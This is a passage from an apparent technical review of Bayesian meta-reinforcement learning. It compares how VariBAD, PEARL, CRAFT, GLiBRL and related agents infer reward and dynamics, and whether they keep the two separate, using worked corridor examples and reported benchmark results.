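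In the corridor, a trained agent goes straight to its own goal. Logs from tasks with the goal at A show moves to the left and a reward at A, and logs from the other tasks show moves to the right and a reward at B. These logs fit two worlds equally well: one in which the goal is at one end or the other, and one in which both ends always give a reward and some agents happen to go left. More logs of the same kind would not distinguish between them. If an agent learned the second version and then found A empty, it would have no basis for concluding that the goal must be at B.

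Dorfman and colleagues call this MDP ambiguity. Data from two tasks are ambiguous if a single Markov decision process, run with two different policies, could have produced both sets. Their condition for ruling this out is that every pair of tasks must differ in reward or transition at some state and action that both tasks' data include. In the corridor, the two goals differ only at the ends, and neither set of logs includes the other's end. Tasks with the same goal and different slip rates don't have this problem, since their logs cover the same moves. The data could therefore be good enough to teach the agent to infer the slip rate but not the goal.

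They propose two remedies.

- Policy replaying changes how the data are collected. For each task, the experimenter picks one of the trained agents at random, runs it in that task, and repeats. Agents trained to reach B now also run in tasks where the goal is at A, and find B without its reward. As the same random mixture of policies acts in every task, the actions also stop being evidence about the task.
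- Reward relabelling works on existing logs. The experimenter takes a recorded path from one task and replaces its rewards with those that another task would have given for the same states and actions. This requires known reward functions during training and tasks that differ only in reward.

They tested the remedies in seven domains, using relabelling where the reward varied and replaying where the dynamics varied.

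| Domain | What varies | Do the logs overlap where tasks differ? | Result without the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, Semi-circle, Ant-Semi-circle | Goal position, with reward only near the goal | No | Poor |
| Half-Cheetah-Vel, Reacher-Image | Target speed or position, with reward at every step | Yes | Little different |
| Wind | Wind that shifts every move | Yes | Little different |
| Escape-Room | Position of the only exit | No | Poor |

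The failure was easy to recognize in Semi-circle, where the goal lies somewhere on an arc. Without relabelling, the agent concluded that the goal was at the first point of the arc it visited. Nearly every log in its training data had ended in a reward, so it had learned to treat reaching a point as evidence that the goal was there. With relabelling, the agent searched along the arc in the first episode and went directly to the goal in the second, which none of the agents in the logs had done.

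The variety of the data also affected the return. In Ant-Semi-circle, the same problem with a four-legged robot, the average return was 171.8 when the logged agents had started from positions spread over a large area, and 99.2 when they had always started from the same place. Adding CQL, an algorithm for learning from recorded data, raised these figures only to 176.0 and 112.4.

None of the seven domains varies reward and dynamics together, so the experiments do not show how the remedies work on crossed tasks. On such tasks, relabelling would have to swap rewards only between tasks that share a slip rate. A path recorded at a slip rate of 0.1 contains few slips, so giving it the rewards of a task with a slip rate of 0.4 would teach the agent the wrong dynamics for that task. In a fully crossed design, relabelling can still cover all the goals under this restriction. Policy replaying does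 not need the restriction, because each run takes place in the task it describes, but it does need access to the tasks.

### Two beliefs, one decision

Even when the posterior splits exactly into a reward belief and a dynamics belief, the agent's decision depends on both. In the noisy corridor, suppose the agent is at A with five steps left and is offered 0.5 to stop. The value of walking to B is the probability of arriving multiplied by the probability that B gives a reward. The first probability depends only on the dynamics belief and the second only on the reward belief.

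| Dynamics belief | Reward belief | Value of walking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of slip rate 0.1 | Certain of B | 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.73 | Walk |
| Certain of slip rate 0.1 | A and B equally likely | 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46 | Stop |
| Certain of slip rate 0.4 | Certain of B | 0.34 × 0.8 = 0.27 | Stop |

Changing either belief is enough to change the best action. The structured model of Perez and colleagues allows for this. Its reward and dynamics variables each help predict only their own kind of observation, but the choice of action depends on both. Even an agent that stores its two beliefs entirely separately therefore needs a policy that uses both.

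## One shared latent variable with two decoders: VariBAD

To compute the posterior exactly, an agent needs the true reward and transition functions for every value of the hidden parameters. VariBAD replaces both with learned networks. It describes each task by a short vector m, the latent variable, and learns one network for the reward function R(r | s, a, s′, m) and another for the transition function P(s′ | s, a, m), both shared across all tasks. Because both networks take the same m as input, the agent can predict rewards and next states from a single belief over m.

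### From experience to a belief

VariBAD consists of an encoder, two decoders and a policy. The encoder is a recurrent network, like RL²'s. After every step, it outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of m. These define a Gaussian belief with a diagonal covariance matrix, so the coordinates of m are independent under this belief. Before the first step, every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1.

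The decoders run only during training. The reward decoder predicts the reward from a state, an action, the next state and a sample of m drawn from the belief. The transition decoder predicts the next state from a state, an action and a sample of m. In the corridor, the reward decoder would have to get the goal's location from m, and the transition decoder would have to get the slip rate.

The policy takes the current state and the mean and variance of the belief as input, so it can act differently when the agent is unsure. It has no memory of its own and gets information about the task's history only through the belief. In a new task, the encoder and policy run with fixed weights.

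### The training objective

After t steps of a task, Zintgraf and colleagues train the encoder and decoders to maximize

ELBO(t) = E[ log p(τ_H | m) ] − KL( q(m | τ_t) ‖ q(m | τ_{t−1}) ),

where q is the encoder's belief, τ_t is the experience up to step t, and τ_H is the full record of states and rewards up to the end of training on that task. The expectation is over samples of m from the current belief, and the actions count as given. The first term measures how well the decoders predict the record. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it penalizes changes in the belief that don't improve the predictions enough. ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound". In the standard version, which has a fixed prior in the second term, the expression can never exceed the log probability that the model gives to the whole record.

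Using the previous belief as the prior imitates Bayes' rule, in which the posterior after one step becomes the prior for the next. Summing the objective over all values of t trains the encoder to form a belief from any amount of experience.

The encoder receives only past steps, but the decoders have to predict future steps as well as past ones. They can be trained to do this because the full trajectory has already been recorded by training time. Having to predict future steps forces the encoder to store what the agent's experience implies about places it has not yet visited, such as the far end of the corridor.

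The first term splits into a sum:

log p(τ_H | m) = log p(s₀ | m) + Σ log P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, m) + Σ log R(r_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, m).

The exact posterior divides in the same way into transition factors and reward factors, but its transition factors contain only the dynamics parameters d and its reward factors contain only the reward parameters g. In VariBAD, both sums contain all of m.

The objective also affects how the belief represents uncertainty. Suppose the agent has no evidence about whether the goal is at A or B. If half the samples of m decoded to 99 percent confidence in A and the other half to 99 percent confidence in B, the average log probability of the true goal would be −2.31. If every sample decoded to 50 percent for each, it would be −0.69, which is better. The prediction term therefore favors giving "the goal could be at either end" its own location in the latent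 space over spreading the belief across a location for A and a location for B. So the variance of m can be a poor guide to the agent's uncertainty, and reading the belief through a decoder is safer. Consistent with this explanation, when Zintgraf and colleagues removed the KL term, the variance collapsed but performance fell only slightly.

A single objective combines these predictions with the agent's expected return, but in practice Zintgraf and colleagues block the return's gradient at the policy's input, so that only prediction shapes the encoder. Letting the gradient through improved performance slightly on AntDir. On AntGoal, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find a goal position, it could reduce performance significantly if the two objectives were badly balanced. It also made training take about 66 percent longer.

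Blocking the policy loss's gradient from the encoder keeps that loss from distorting the belief. It also means that the encoder isn't trained to store information useful to the policy unless that information also helps a decoder.

### A readable belief in a small grid

The clearest demonstration is a 5 by 5 gridworld with a hidden goal. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, loses 0.1 for each step off the goal and gains 1 for each step on it. An episode lasts 15 steps, and training covers four episodes per task. Zintgraf and colleagues gave m five dimensions and trained the agent 20 times from different random seeds.

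The reward decoder has 25 outputs, one for each cell, which together form a map of the agent's belief about where the goal is. At first, every cell that could hold the goal has some probability. The probability drops to zero in each cell the agent visits without finding the goal, and once the agent finds it, the probability concentrates on that cell. The decoder's probabilities are generally slightly higher than those of the exact posterior.

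From the third episode on, VariBAD performed as well as an agent that knows the goal. The Bayes-optimal agent reached that level one episode earlier. VariBAD learned the exact Bayes-optimal strategy in 4 of the 20 runs, while RL² came very close but never learned it exactly. When the test continued beyond the four episodes of training, RL² got worse, but VariBAD's belief did not change.

The journal version of the paper tests whether the decoders really need to predict both past and future.

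| Steps the decoder predicts | Map before the agent finds the goal | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Past and future | Rules out visited cells, keeps the others | Good |
| Past only | Low probability everywhere | Worse |
| Future only | High on unvisited cells, but also on some visited ones | Good |
| Next step only | Low or spurious probabilities | Worse |

A decoder that predicts only the past can do well by predicting no reward anywhere, because the agent receives no reward until it finds the goal. A decoder that predicts only the future makes mistakes about visited cells, because the agent rarely returns to them and those mistakes add little to the training loss. The policy still performed well despite these mistakes. Someone diagnosing an agent could therefore find an error in the decoded belief that does not affect the agent's behavior.

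Other tests varied the prior and the size of m. With a fixed prior, the belief's variance rose after the agent found the goal, when it should have fallen, and performance was significantly worse in a task where a point robot searches a semicircle. An m with only one or two dimensions was too small for the grid and for AntGoal. Making m far too large, with 1,000 dimensions for the grid and 300 for AntGoal, did comparatively little harm. A designer can therefore leave room in m for both reward and dynamics.

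None of this tests inference about dynamics. Moves in the grid always succeed, so the agent has only the goal to infer.

### The transition decoder was off

The larger experiments use simulated robots in AntDir, HalfCheetahDir, HalfCheetahVel and Walker, and in two more environments that vary only the reward. AntGoal changes the hidden goal position, and Humanoid changes the running direction.

VariBAD adapted within the first episode in these environments. Over 10 training runs in each, it outperformed RL² in all but HalfCheetahVel, where the two performed equally well. VariBAD was also tested on three Meta-World robot-arm benchmarks in which the target position varies. It solved the reaching and pushing tasks completely, but only 6 of 20 runs learned anything on the task of picking up and placing an object.

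Zintgraf and colleagues report in an appendix that they used only the reward decoder in all the MuJoCo environments, including Walker, where this performed better even though the dynamics change. Their published settings also turn off the transition decoder for the grid, the point robot and the pushing task. These results therefore come from agents trained with only the reward decoder, although the paper's diagrams and equations include both.

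Walker is the only one of these environments where dynamics inference could matter. Its reward function is the same in every task, and a reward decoder that receives the states before and after a step, as in the equations, can predict the reward without knowing the robot's physical parameters, so m doesn't have to contain them. VariBAD may have succeeded on Walker because m held some information about the physics anyway, or because one gait works across the whole range of parameters. The returns don't distinguish between these explanations.

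In a crossed task, leaving out the transition decoder could lead the agent to make the wrong choice even if it infers the goal perfectly. In the corridor where the agent at A can accept 0.5 to stop, the best choice depends on the slip rate, but the reward decoder can predict every reward from the agent's position and the goal. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to store the slip rate. The policy can't make up for this, because it has no memory in which to track the slip rate and its gradient doesn't reach the encoder. Turning on the transition decoder would push the encoder to store the slip rate.

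### What two decoders leave mixed

Even with both decoders on, the objective doesn't reserve separate coordinates of m for reward and dynamics. Suppose m has two dimensions. Let u be −1 for a goal at A and 1 for a goal at B, and let v be −1 for the low slip rate and 1 for the high one. One encoder might output (u, v), while another might output the same points rotated by 45 degrees, ((u − v)/√2, (u + v)/√2).

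| Task | Unmixed m | Mixed m |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at A, slip rate 0.1 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Goal at A, slip rate 0.4 | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Goal at B, slip rate 0.1 | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Goal at B, slip rate 0.4 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

With the mixed version, the reward decoder can recover u by adding the two coordinates and dividing by √2. The transition decoder can recover v by subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2. A neural network's first layer can do this arithmetic without extra computation, so both versions give identical predictions.

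The two versions respond differently to edits, however. Suppose the agent believes that the goal is at A and the slip rate is 0.4, and a tester flips the sign of the first coordinate to move the believed goal to B. In the unmixed version, (−1, 1) becomes (1, 1), and only the believed goal changes. In the mixed version, (−1.41, 0) becomes (1.41, 0), which moves the believed goal to B but also lowers the believed slip rate to 0.1.

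The KL term creates at most a weak preference between the two versions. The starting belief, a standard Gaussian, is unchanged by rotation. Later beliefs can also be rotated without changing the KL term, as long as both coordinates have the same variance. If the agent has learned more about the floor than about the goal, the variances differ, and the rotated belief has correlated coordinates that a diagonal Gaussian cannot express. With a variance of 1 for the goal and 0.25 for the slip rate, the best diagonal approximation to the rotated belief differs from it by a KL divergence of 0.22, which slightly favors the unmixed version. But Zintgraf and colleagues multiplied the KL term by 0.01 in the grid and by 0.1 in HalfCheetahDir, which would weaken the preference further.

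A tester who knows about the rotation can still undo it, because moving m along one fixed direction changes the goal and moving it along another changes the slip rate. Neural networks can also mix the goal and slip rate in ways that no rotation undoes. For example, a single coordinate could place the four tasks along a line.

| Position on the line | Task |
|---|---|
| −3 | Goal at A, slip rate 0.1 |
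| −1 | Goal at A, slip rate 0.4 |
| 1 | Goal at B, slip rate 0.4 |
| 3 | Goal at B, slip rate 0.1 |

The latent variable's sign gives the goal, and its distance from zero gives the slip rate, so both decoders can predict perfectly. Moving the goal from A to B means adding 2 on the slippery floor and 6 on the other floor, so no single shift changes the goal without changing the slip rate on at least one floor. A designer can rule out arrangements like this by giving reward and dynamics separate latent variables.

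A decoder also shows only what the belief contains, and the policy may not use all of it. In the plain corridor, without the offer, the slip rate never changes the best action, so the policy might not depend on it even if the transition decoder could recover it accurately from m.

### PEARL trains its latent variable to predict value

VariBAD's encoder learns from predictions of what will happen, while the encoder in PEARL, another widely used agent with a single latent variable, learns from predictions of how much reward the agent will collect. In *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained PEARL's encoder through the critic, a network that estimates the future return of each action in each state. A KL term keeps the belief close to a standard Gaussian.

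PEARL's encoder has no recurrence. It turns each step (state, action, reward and next state) into a Gaussian factor and multiplies the factors, so the order of the steps doesn't matter, as with the exact posterior. But each factor covers both the reward and the transition, so the encoder's structure doesn't separate evidence about rewards from evidence about dynamics. The agent explores by posterior sampling, drawing the latent variable once per episode.

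Training the encoder through the critic does even less to make it separate reward from dynamics. In the noisy corridor, the value of walking from A to B was the probability of arriving multiplied by the probability of a reward there. A value of 0.46 could mean a 0.92 chance of arriving and a 0.5 chance of a reward, or a 0.575 chance of arriving and a 0.8 chance of a reward. The critic needs only the product to estimate this value. Its estimates for other states and actions may require the two probabilities separately, but it never has to predict a reward or a movement separately.

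Rakelly and colleagues report that this choice worked better than training the encoder to reconstruct states and rewards, or to maximize the policy's return. They say so in a single sentence, without figures. Their detailed ablations test other features of PEARL:

- A recurrent encoder performed about as well but was slower to train.
- Feeding the encoder older experience from the whole training history significantly hurt performance.
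- Without randomness in the latent variable, the agent could not solve a navigation task with sparse rewards.

Five of their six benchmarks vary only the reward, and the sixth varies only physical parameters. Their finding is therefore some evidence that value prediction leads to higher returns on such tasks, but it doesn't show whether the latent variable held a usable belief about either reward or dynamics.

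PEARL's clearest advantage is that it can reuse old experience, and it needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than earlier methods. However, it adapts to a new task more slowly than VariBAD. When Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two, PEARL performed well only from the third episode on.

### Later agents with a shared latent variable

Several later agents keep VariBAD's basic design. HyperX (2021) adds training bonuses for reaching unfamiliar combinations of state and belief, and for collecting data where the decoder predicts badly.

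*Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Qian, 2025) describes SimBelief, an agent with two beliefs. One is for the specific task and the other is for what that task has in common with other tasks, so they don't correspond to reward and dynamics. The second belief comes from a latent variable that feeds three models, which predict rewards, transitions and the action that led from one state to the next. To compare two tasks, SimBelief adds up the differences between their rewards, transitions and inferred actions, so a large difference in goals can count the same as a large difference in physics. The agent combines the two beliefs into one, which it passes to the policy.

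Zhang and Qian tested SimBelief on six tasks with sparse rewards, where it adapted better than VariBAD, HyperX, PEARL and RL². Five vary the goal or target speed. The sixth, a version of Walker, randomizes the robot's physical parameters and keeps the target speed fixed. The results therefore show progress on inferring rewards and on inferring dynamics, but not on inferring both in the same task.

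CRAFT comes closer to a split inside the encoder. In *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) process state and reward sequences in separate parts of a transformer, then use a further layer to combine them into a single five-dimensional belief. On Meta-World ML10, different manipulation tasks produced large values on different coordinates, which they interpret as a sign that the belief separates different features of a task. But reward and dynamics change together in ML10, so a coordinate that identifies the task could reflect either one.

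CRAFT's encoder also leaves out the agent's actions. Soufi Enavati and colleagues argue that this makes the belief less dependent on the current policy, but for dynamics it can make the belief more dependent on it. Suppose the corridor agent can also choose to wait, and does so half the time. When the agent stays in place, an encoder that receives the actions can distinguish a slip from a wait. After a slip, the belief in the high slip rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Without the actions, staying in place has probability 0.55 at the low slip rate and 0.70 at the high one, so the belief should rise only to 0.56. That figure also depends on how often the agent waits, so the correct update changes with the policy.

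Soufi Enavati and colleagues also provide the missing comparison between one decoder and two, at least for their own agent.

| Average over 15 ML10 tasks | Return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, reward decoder only | 2416.8 | 0.52 |
| CRAFT, reward and state decoders | 2053.6 | 0.45 |
| VariBAD | 1547.3 | 0.33 |

Adding the state decoder, which plays the role of VariBAD's transition decoder, lowered the average return by 15 percent. The effect varied widely between tasks. Success at inserting a peg fell from 0.53 to 0.18, while success at opening a window rose from 0.82 to 0.99. The researchers suggest that the state decoder constrains the belief too much, partly because it uses actions that the encoder never receives. The belief also had only five dimensions to serve both decoders, which may have contributed. They did not test a version whose encoder receives the actions, so the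 result may not carry over to VariBAD.

The VariBAD, PEARL and CRAFT experiments found higher returns without state prediction, but none measured how accurately the agent had inferred the dynamics. A designer who wants to read the agent's belief about the dynamics from a shared latent variable still has good reason to train a transition decoder, and to measure both the accuracy of that belief and any loss in return.

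## Giving reward and dynamics their own latent variables

When both decoders take the same latent variable as input, as in VariBAD, changing that variable to move the believed goal can also change the believed slip rate. A designer can prevent this by using two vectors, z_r for reward and z_d for dynamics, and giving each decoder only its own vector. The agent then predicts next states with P(s′ | s, a, z_d) and rewards with R(r | s, a, s′, z_r). Changing z_r does not affect the predicted transitions, however the networks arrange information inside it.

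Giving reward and dynamics their own latent variables, z_r and z_d, separates the agent's predictions but not necessarily the inferences behind them. The agent infers both variables from the same experience, so evidence about one can still affect its belief about the other, depending on how it computes the two beliefs.

### Fitting each belief to its own predictions

Perez and colleagues compared a model with separate latent variables to one with a single joint latent variable of the same total size. Neither has an encoder. For each task, the agent keeps a mean and a variance for every coordinate of its latent variables, and adjusts them by gradient descent. In the separate version, it maximizes

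E[ Σ log P(s′ | s, a, z_d) + Σ log R(r | s, a, s′, z_r) ] − KL( q(z_d) ‖ p(z_d) ) − KL( q(z_r) ‖ p(z_r) ),

where q is the current belief, p is a standard Gaussian prior, and the sums run over the steps so far. During training, the same procedure also adjusts the decoders' weights. In a new task the weights stay fixed, both beliefs return to the prior, and the agent takes 100 gradient steps on them after every 10 steps of experience.

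No term in this objective contains both z_d and z_r, so once the weights are fixed, the problem splits into two independent problems. Transitions can change only the belief about z_d, and rewards only the belief about z_r, as in the exact posterior for crossed tasks.

The agent chooses actions by planning instead of using a trained policy. At each step, it draws 512 candidate action sequences, predicts the states and rewards each would produce, and shifts its search toward the best 10 percent. After several rounds, it executes the first action and plans again. Its predictions use samples from both beliefs, so the planner takes uncertainty about the task into account. Because the planner has no weights, it can't learn to ignore one of its inputs, as a trained policy might.

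Perez and colleagues demonstrated the inference on a cart that has to swing up a pole and bring the pole's tip to a target. The motor's strength, the pole's length and the target's position were hidden, and each had its own latent variable. After 200 steps of random actions, the estimates were accurate. When they later moved the target, only the estimate of its position changed.

This is the desired behavior, but the test was easy. The agent used the true equations of the cart and pole, with latent variables in place of the unknown numbers, so it did not have to learn a model. The result shows that this kind of inference changes the right estimate when the model already has the right structure. A learned model could still fail, for instance if its reward decoder needed information about the dynamics that was missing from the observed states.

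### The ant with a crippled leg

The harder test used a simulated four-legged robot in MuJoCo. One of the robot's legs did not respond to commands, and the robot earned reward for moving in a hidden direction. Which leg failed was a dynamics parameter, and the direction was a reward parameter. The researchers reserved one of the eight compass directions for a later test, and combining the other seven with the four legs gave 28 tasks. They trained on 12 of these, chosen so that every leg and every remaining direction appeared at least once, and tested on five of the other 16. The separate model had two four-dimensional latent variables, and the joint model had a single eight-dimensional one.

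The two models did equally well on the five new combinations. Both outperformed PEARL, even though PEARL had up to 15 times as much training data. The separate model did best on the reserved direction.

The tie barely tests the earlier argument that separate latent variables need data from only 30 settings, while a joint one needs a sizable fraction of 1,000 combinations. The ant has 4 + 7 = 11 settings and 28 combinations. Its 12 training tasks slightly exceed the number of settings and equal 43 percent of the number of combinations, so both models had about as much data as the argument requires. On a 20 by 20 grid, 40 training tasks would match the number of settings but cover only 10 percent of the combinations, so a difference between the models would be much easier to detect. Perez and colleagues also expect the separate model to gain an advantage as the number of factors grows.

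The 12 training tasks also fell far short of pairing every leg with every direction. If each leg appeared in three tasks and each direction in one or two, the direction carried about 1.2 bits of information about the leg, out of a possible 2. A model with a joint latent variable could have learned these accidental pairings and wrongly applied them to new combinations. If it did, the effect was too small to lower its reward relative to the separate model.

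A plausible explanation for the separate model's advantage on the new direction is that only its reward decoder receives unfamiliar input. A new direction pushes the latent variable into a region the decoders were not trained on. With a joint variable, the dynamics decoder receives that input too, and its predictions may suffer even though nothing about the robot's legs is new. However, the evidence comes from a single reserved direction, halfway between two trained ones, and Perez and colleagues conclude only that separate variables can help "under some circumstances".

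The ant experiment measured reward but did not test whether z_d encoded the leg and z_r the direction. The training procedure also uses knowledge of how the tasks are related. The designer has to specify which aspects vary, and related training tasks share a belief about what they have in common.

### Labels for each factor

Wu and colleagues rely on such knowledge more directly. Their agent extends PEARL by replacing its single encoder with one encoder per factor, and every training task has a label for each factor, such as "speed 7, physics 12". Each label identifies a setting without giving its numerical value. The policy receives the encoders' concatenated outputs.

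Unlike the fitted beliefs of Perez and colleagues, each encoder here receives the whole record of states, actions and rewards. Nothing in the architecture stops the physics encoder from using rewards to identify the goal. The labels discourage this through an additional training loss,

λ Σ_j KL( q_j(z_j | experience) ‖ N(μ̄_j, Σ̄_j) ),

where j runs over the factors and N(μ̄_j, Σ̄_j) is a target Gaussian for the task's label on factor j. The target is a running average of what the encoder has produced for that label. At each update, the mean becomes 0.99 times its old value plus 0.01 times the encoder's latest output, and the variance follows the same rule.

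Suppose the physics encoder in the corridor outputs 1 for a slip rate of 0.4 when the goal is at A, and 2 for the same slip rate when the goal is at B. The running average settles near 1.5. With variances of 1, each output incurs a penalty of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, which disappears only when the encoder gives the same output for both goals. If a slip rate of 0.4 always came with a goal at A, there would be no penalty, so the method requires tasks in which at least some slip rates appear with more than one goal.

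The penalty would also disappear if the encoder gave the same output for every slip rate. The method relies on PEARL's critic to keep different labels apart, because the critic must distinguish tasks whose returns differ. A physics setting that barely affects the return could therefore have little effect on the encoder's output. Consistent with this, a two-dimensional projection of the learned representations on the cheetah tasks showed clearly distinct groups for different target speeds, while the physics settings formed a looser pattern in which similar settings tended to lie near each other.

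Wu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of simulated tasks, training on half the combinations in each.

| Robot | Goal settings | Physics settings | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running at a target speed | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Ant walking to a target position | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| Arm inserting a peg into a tilted hole | 4 directions of tilt | 20 | 80 |

The first two vary reward and dynamics independently, but the third separates them less cleanly because tilting the hole also changes how the peg makes contact with it.

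For a new combination of goal and physics, the agent can skip inference and act on the stored averages for the two labels, joined together. In simulation, this worked significantly better than a policy trained on all the tasks without information about which one it faced. It also worked better than letting either PEARL or the new agent infer the task from eight trajectories. Wu and colleagues suggest that the averages benefit from all the data collected in training, while experience from a single task can be biased.

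The agent did best when the researchers told it which settings it faced, and less well when it inferred them from experience. When both agents inferred the task from two trajectories, the one with separate encoders performed about as well as ordinary PEARL. These experiments are good evidence that the policy can recombine separate descriptions of goal and physics, but they do not show that separate encoders infer either one more accurately.

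The real-robot experiment comes closer to testing separation. A FANUC arm gathered experience with the hole tilted in one direction, and the physics encoder used it to produce a description of the real arm's physics. The researchers combined this description with the goal averages from simulation for the other three directions. The arm succeeded in 73.3 percent of trials on those directions without practicing on them. If the physics description had also contained the original tilt direction, transferring it would probably have caused errors. A more precise test would measure how much physics descriptions inferred under different goals disagree.

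The labels have practical costs:

- Every training task needs a label for each factor. A simulator can provide these for free, but recorded data from real robots often cannot.
- The labels have to repeat. If the designer draws a new friction value from a continuous range for every task, no two tasks share a physics label and the loss has nothing to align. Grouping nearby values under one label is a possible remedy.
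- Using the stored averages on a new combination requires its labels in advance. For an unfamiliar setting, the agent first needs experience in one task that has it.

The method tolerated sparse training data reasonably well. With 10 percent of the cheetah combinations, each label appeared in only about two training tasks. Performance fell, but the agent still clearly outperformed PEARL acting on its prior alone. Training failed when the target was the most recent output for each label instead of the running average.

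### Exact beliefs from linear task models

Labels are unnecessary if the agent can compute each posterior directly. You and Kurniawati achieve this in their agent, GLiBRL, by restricting where the unknown quantities appear. Neural networks turn each step into a list of features, and the hidden task parameters are the weights on those features:

r = φ_R(s, a, s′) w + noise, and s′ = φ_T(s, a) V + noise.

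Here φ_R and φ_T are learned feature networks that all tasks share. Each task has its own vector of reward weights, w, and its own matrix of transition weights, V. The features can be complicated functions of the state and action, but the predictions are linear in w and V. The prior treats the reward parameters as independent of the transition parameters.

To derive the update for the reward, put the features of N steps in a matrix C with one row per step, and the N rewards in a vector r. Let the noise have variance σ², and let the prior on w be a Gaussian with mean M and precision Ξ/σ², where precision is the inverse of variance. Up to a constant, the log posterior of w is

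−(1/2σ²) [ (r − Cw)ᵀ(r − Cw) + (w − M)ᵀ Ξ (w − M) ].

The first term penalizes weights that predict the rewards badly, and the second penalizes weights far from the prior mean. Expanding both and collecting the terms that contain w gives

wᵀ(CᵀC + Ξ)w − 2wᵀ(Cᵀr + ΞM).

This is the form of another Gaussian, with

Ξ′ = Ξ + CᵀC and M′ = Ξ′⁻¹(ΞM + Cᵀr).

The agent does not know the noise level, so it keeps a belief about that too, using two numbers, ν and Ω, whose ratio ν/Ω is the expected value of 1/σ². The terms left over from the expansion provide the update:

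ν′ = ν + N and Ω′ = Ω + rᵀr + MᵀΞM − M′ᵀΞ′M′.

The transition update has the same form, with next states in place of rewards and φ_T in place of φ_R. Because the reward formulas do not contain V and the transition formulas do not contain w, the posterior within this model is exactly the product of a belief about w and a belief about V. If real rewards are not linear in the learned features, the model is wrong even though the calculation is still exact.

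### A cart on one axis

The simplest case has one reward feature and one transition feature. Suppose a cart starts at position 0 and its reward is w times its position, plus noise. The cart should move right if w is positive and left if w is negative. It pushes right twice, reaching positions 1 and 2, and receives rewards of 1.2 and 1.8. The starting values below match GLiBRL's settings for HalfCheetahDir.

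| | Ξ | Mean of w | Ω | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After position 1, reward 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.72 | 3 |
| After position 2, reward 1.8 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.84 | 4 |

For the second step, Ξ rises by 2² to 6, and the new mean is (2 × 0.6 + 2 × 1.8)/6 = 0.8. Processing both steps at once gives (1 × 1.2 + 2 × 1.8)/6, which is also 0.8, so the order of the data does not matter. The expected value of 1/σ² is 4/1.84, or 2.17, which makes the uncertainty about w roughly 0.28 either way.

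The same two steps also provide evidence about the floor. Suppose the cart's displacement is v times the strength of its push, and both pushes had strength 2 and moved it by 1. With the same starting values, the precision term for v becomes 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and its mean becomes (2 + 2)/9 = 0.44. Rewards of −1.2 and −1.8 would have made the mean of w −0.8 but left the mean of v at 0.44.

As in the corridor, the floor can still affect how much the agent learns about the reward. If the same pushes had moved the cart only to positions 0.5 and 1, Ξ for the reward would have reached 2.25 instead of 6, and the agent's estimate of w would have been less certain.

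### From the beliefs to the policy

GLiBRL trains its feature networks to maximize the probability of the recorded data, averaged over all possible weights. Because the model is linear, this average has an exact formula, which is the sum of a transition part and a reward part. Unlike VariBAD and PEARL, GLiBRL does not have to approximate its posterior.

The two models share their lower layers, which process raw states and actions, so during training, errors in predicting rewards can change the features used to predict transitions. In a new task, all the features are fixed, so reward errors can no longer change them.

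The policy receives only the posterior means, because You and Kurniawati found that including the uncertainties made training unstable. They also rescale the reward means to a length of almost 1. In the cart example, means of 0.6 and 0.8 would both become nearly 1, so the policy's input would not show that the evidence had grown stronger. With many features, rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the weights but still discards their overall size. The policy receives the transition means as the rescaled products in MMᵀ, which are the same for M and −M. On the cart's axis, a floor that reversed every push would therefore give the policy the same input as an ordinary one.

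These choices improved performance. In a comparison over 10 training runs on Meta-World ML10, success rates were low when the policy received either the unscaled means or a summary of them learned by a network. Rescaling accounted for most of the gain. But the posterior is a better source than the policy's input for an observer who wants to know what the agent has inferred. An agent deciding whether exploring is worthwhile may also need the uncertainty that the policy never receives.

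### What GLiBRL's scores measure

On HalfCheetahDir, AntDir and HalfCheetahVel, GLiBRL matched or outperformed RL², VariBAD and the transformer-based TrMRL with a tenth of their training steps, and its returns were up to 1.5 times theirs. Part of that efficiency comes from its learning algorithm, which can reuse old data. PEARL is a fairer comparison because it uses the same algorithm and trained for the same number of steps. GLiBRL's returns were up to 1.8 times PEARL's.

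Only the reward varies in these three environments, so GLiBRL's advantage there may come from inferring reward better, but it cannot come from separating reward from dynamics.

Meta-World does require both. GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate on ML10 and ML45, though it did not lead on every task. The table gives each method's rank among seven methods on five test tasks, averaged over training, where lower is better. MAML learns starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task, and ECET is another transformer-based agent.

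| | GLiBRL | MAML | ECET | RL² | VariBAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML10 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.54 | 3.10 | 3.94 |
| ML45 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.72 | 3.07 | 3.83 |

GLiBRL differs from these agents in having exact updates, learned noise levels, rescaled inputs and separate posteriors for reward and transitions, and You and Kurniawati did not test a version in which one set of weights served both predictions. The scores are therefore good evidence for the design as a whole, but they do not show how much the separation contributed. Reward and transitions also change together in Meta-World, so the benchmark would not show whether the agent could handle new pairings of the two.

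Another of their experiments, more relevant to separation, varied the number of transition features from 4 to 32 while keeping 256 reward features. Adding transition features reduced the error in predicting transitions and didn't affect the error in predicting rewards. Adding reward features reduced only the reward error. This confirms that the two models work independently in practice, but the experiment tested their capacity, not the beliefs they form in a particular task.

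Comparing agents by prediction error can also be misleading. On both ML10 and ML45, the version of the noise model with larger prediction errors had the higher success rate. This was the simpler version on ML10 and the full version on ML45. A likely reason, according to You and Kurniawati, is that a more successful robot touches and moves more objects, which makes its experience harder to predict. To compare how well two agents infer dynamics, a tester should therefore evaluate both on the same recorded steps.

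### Retraining one part

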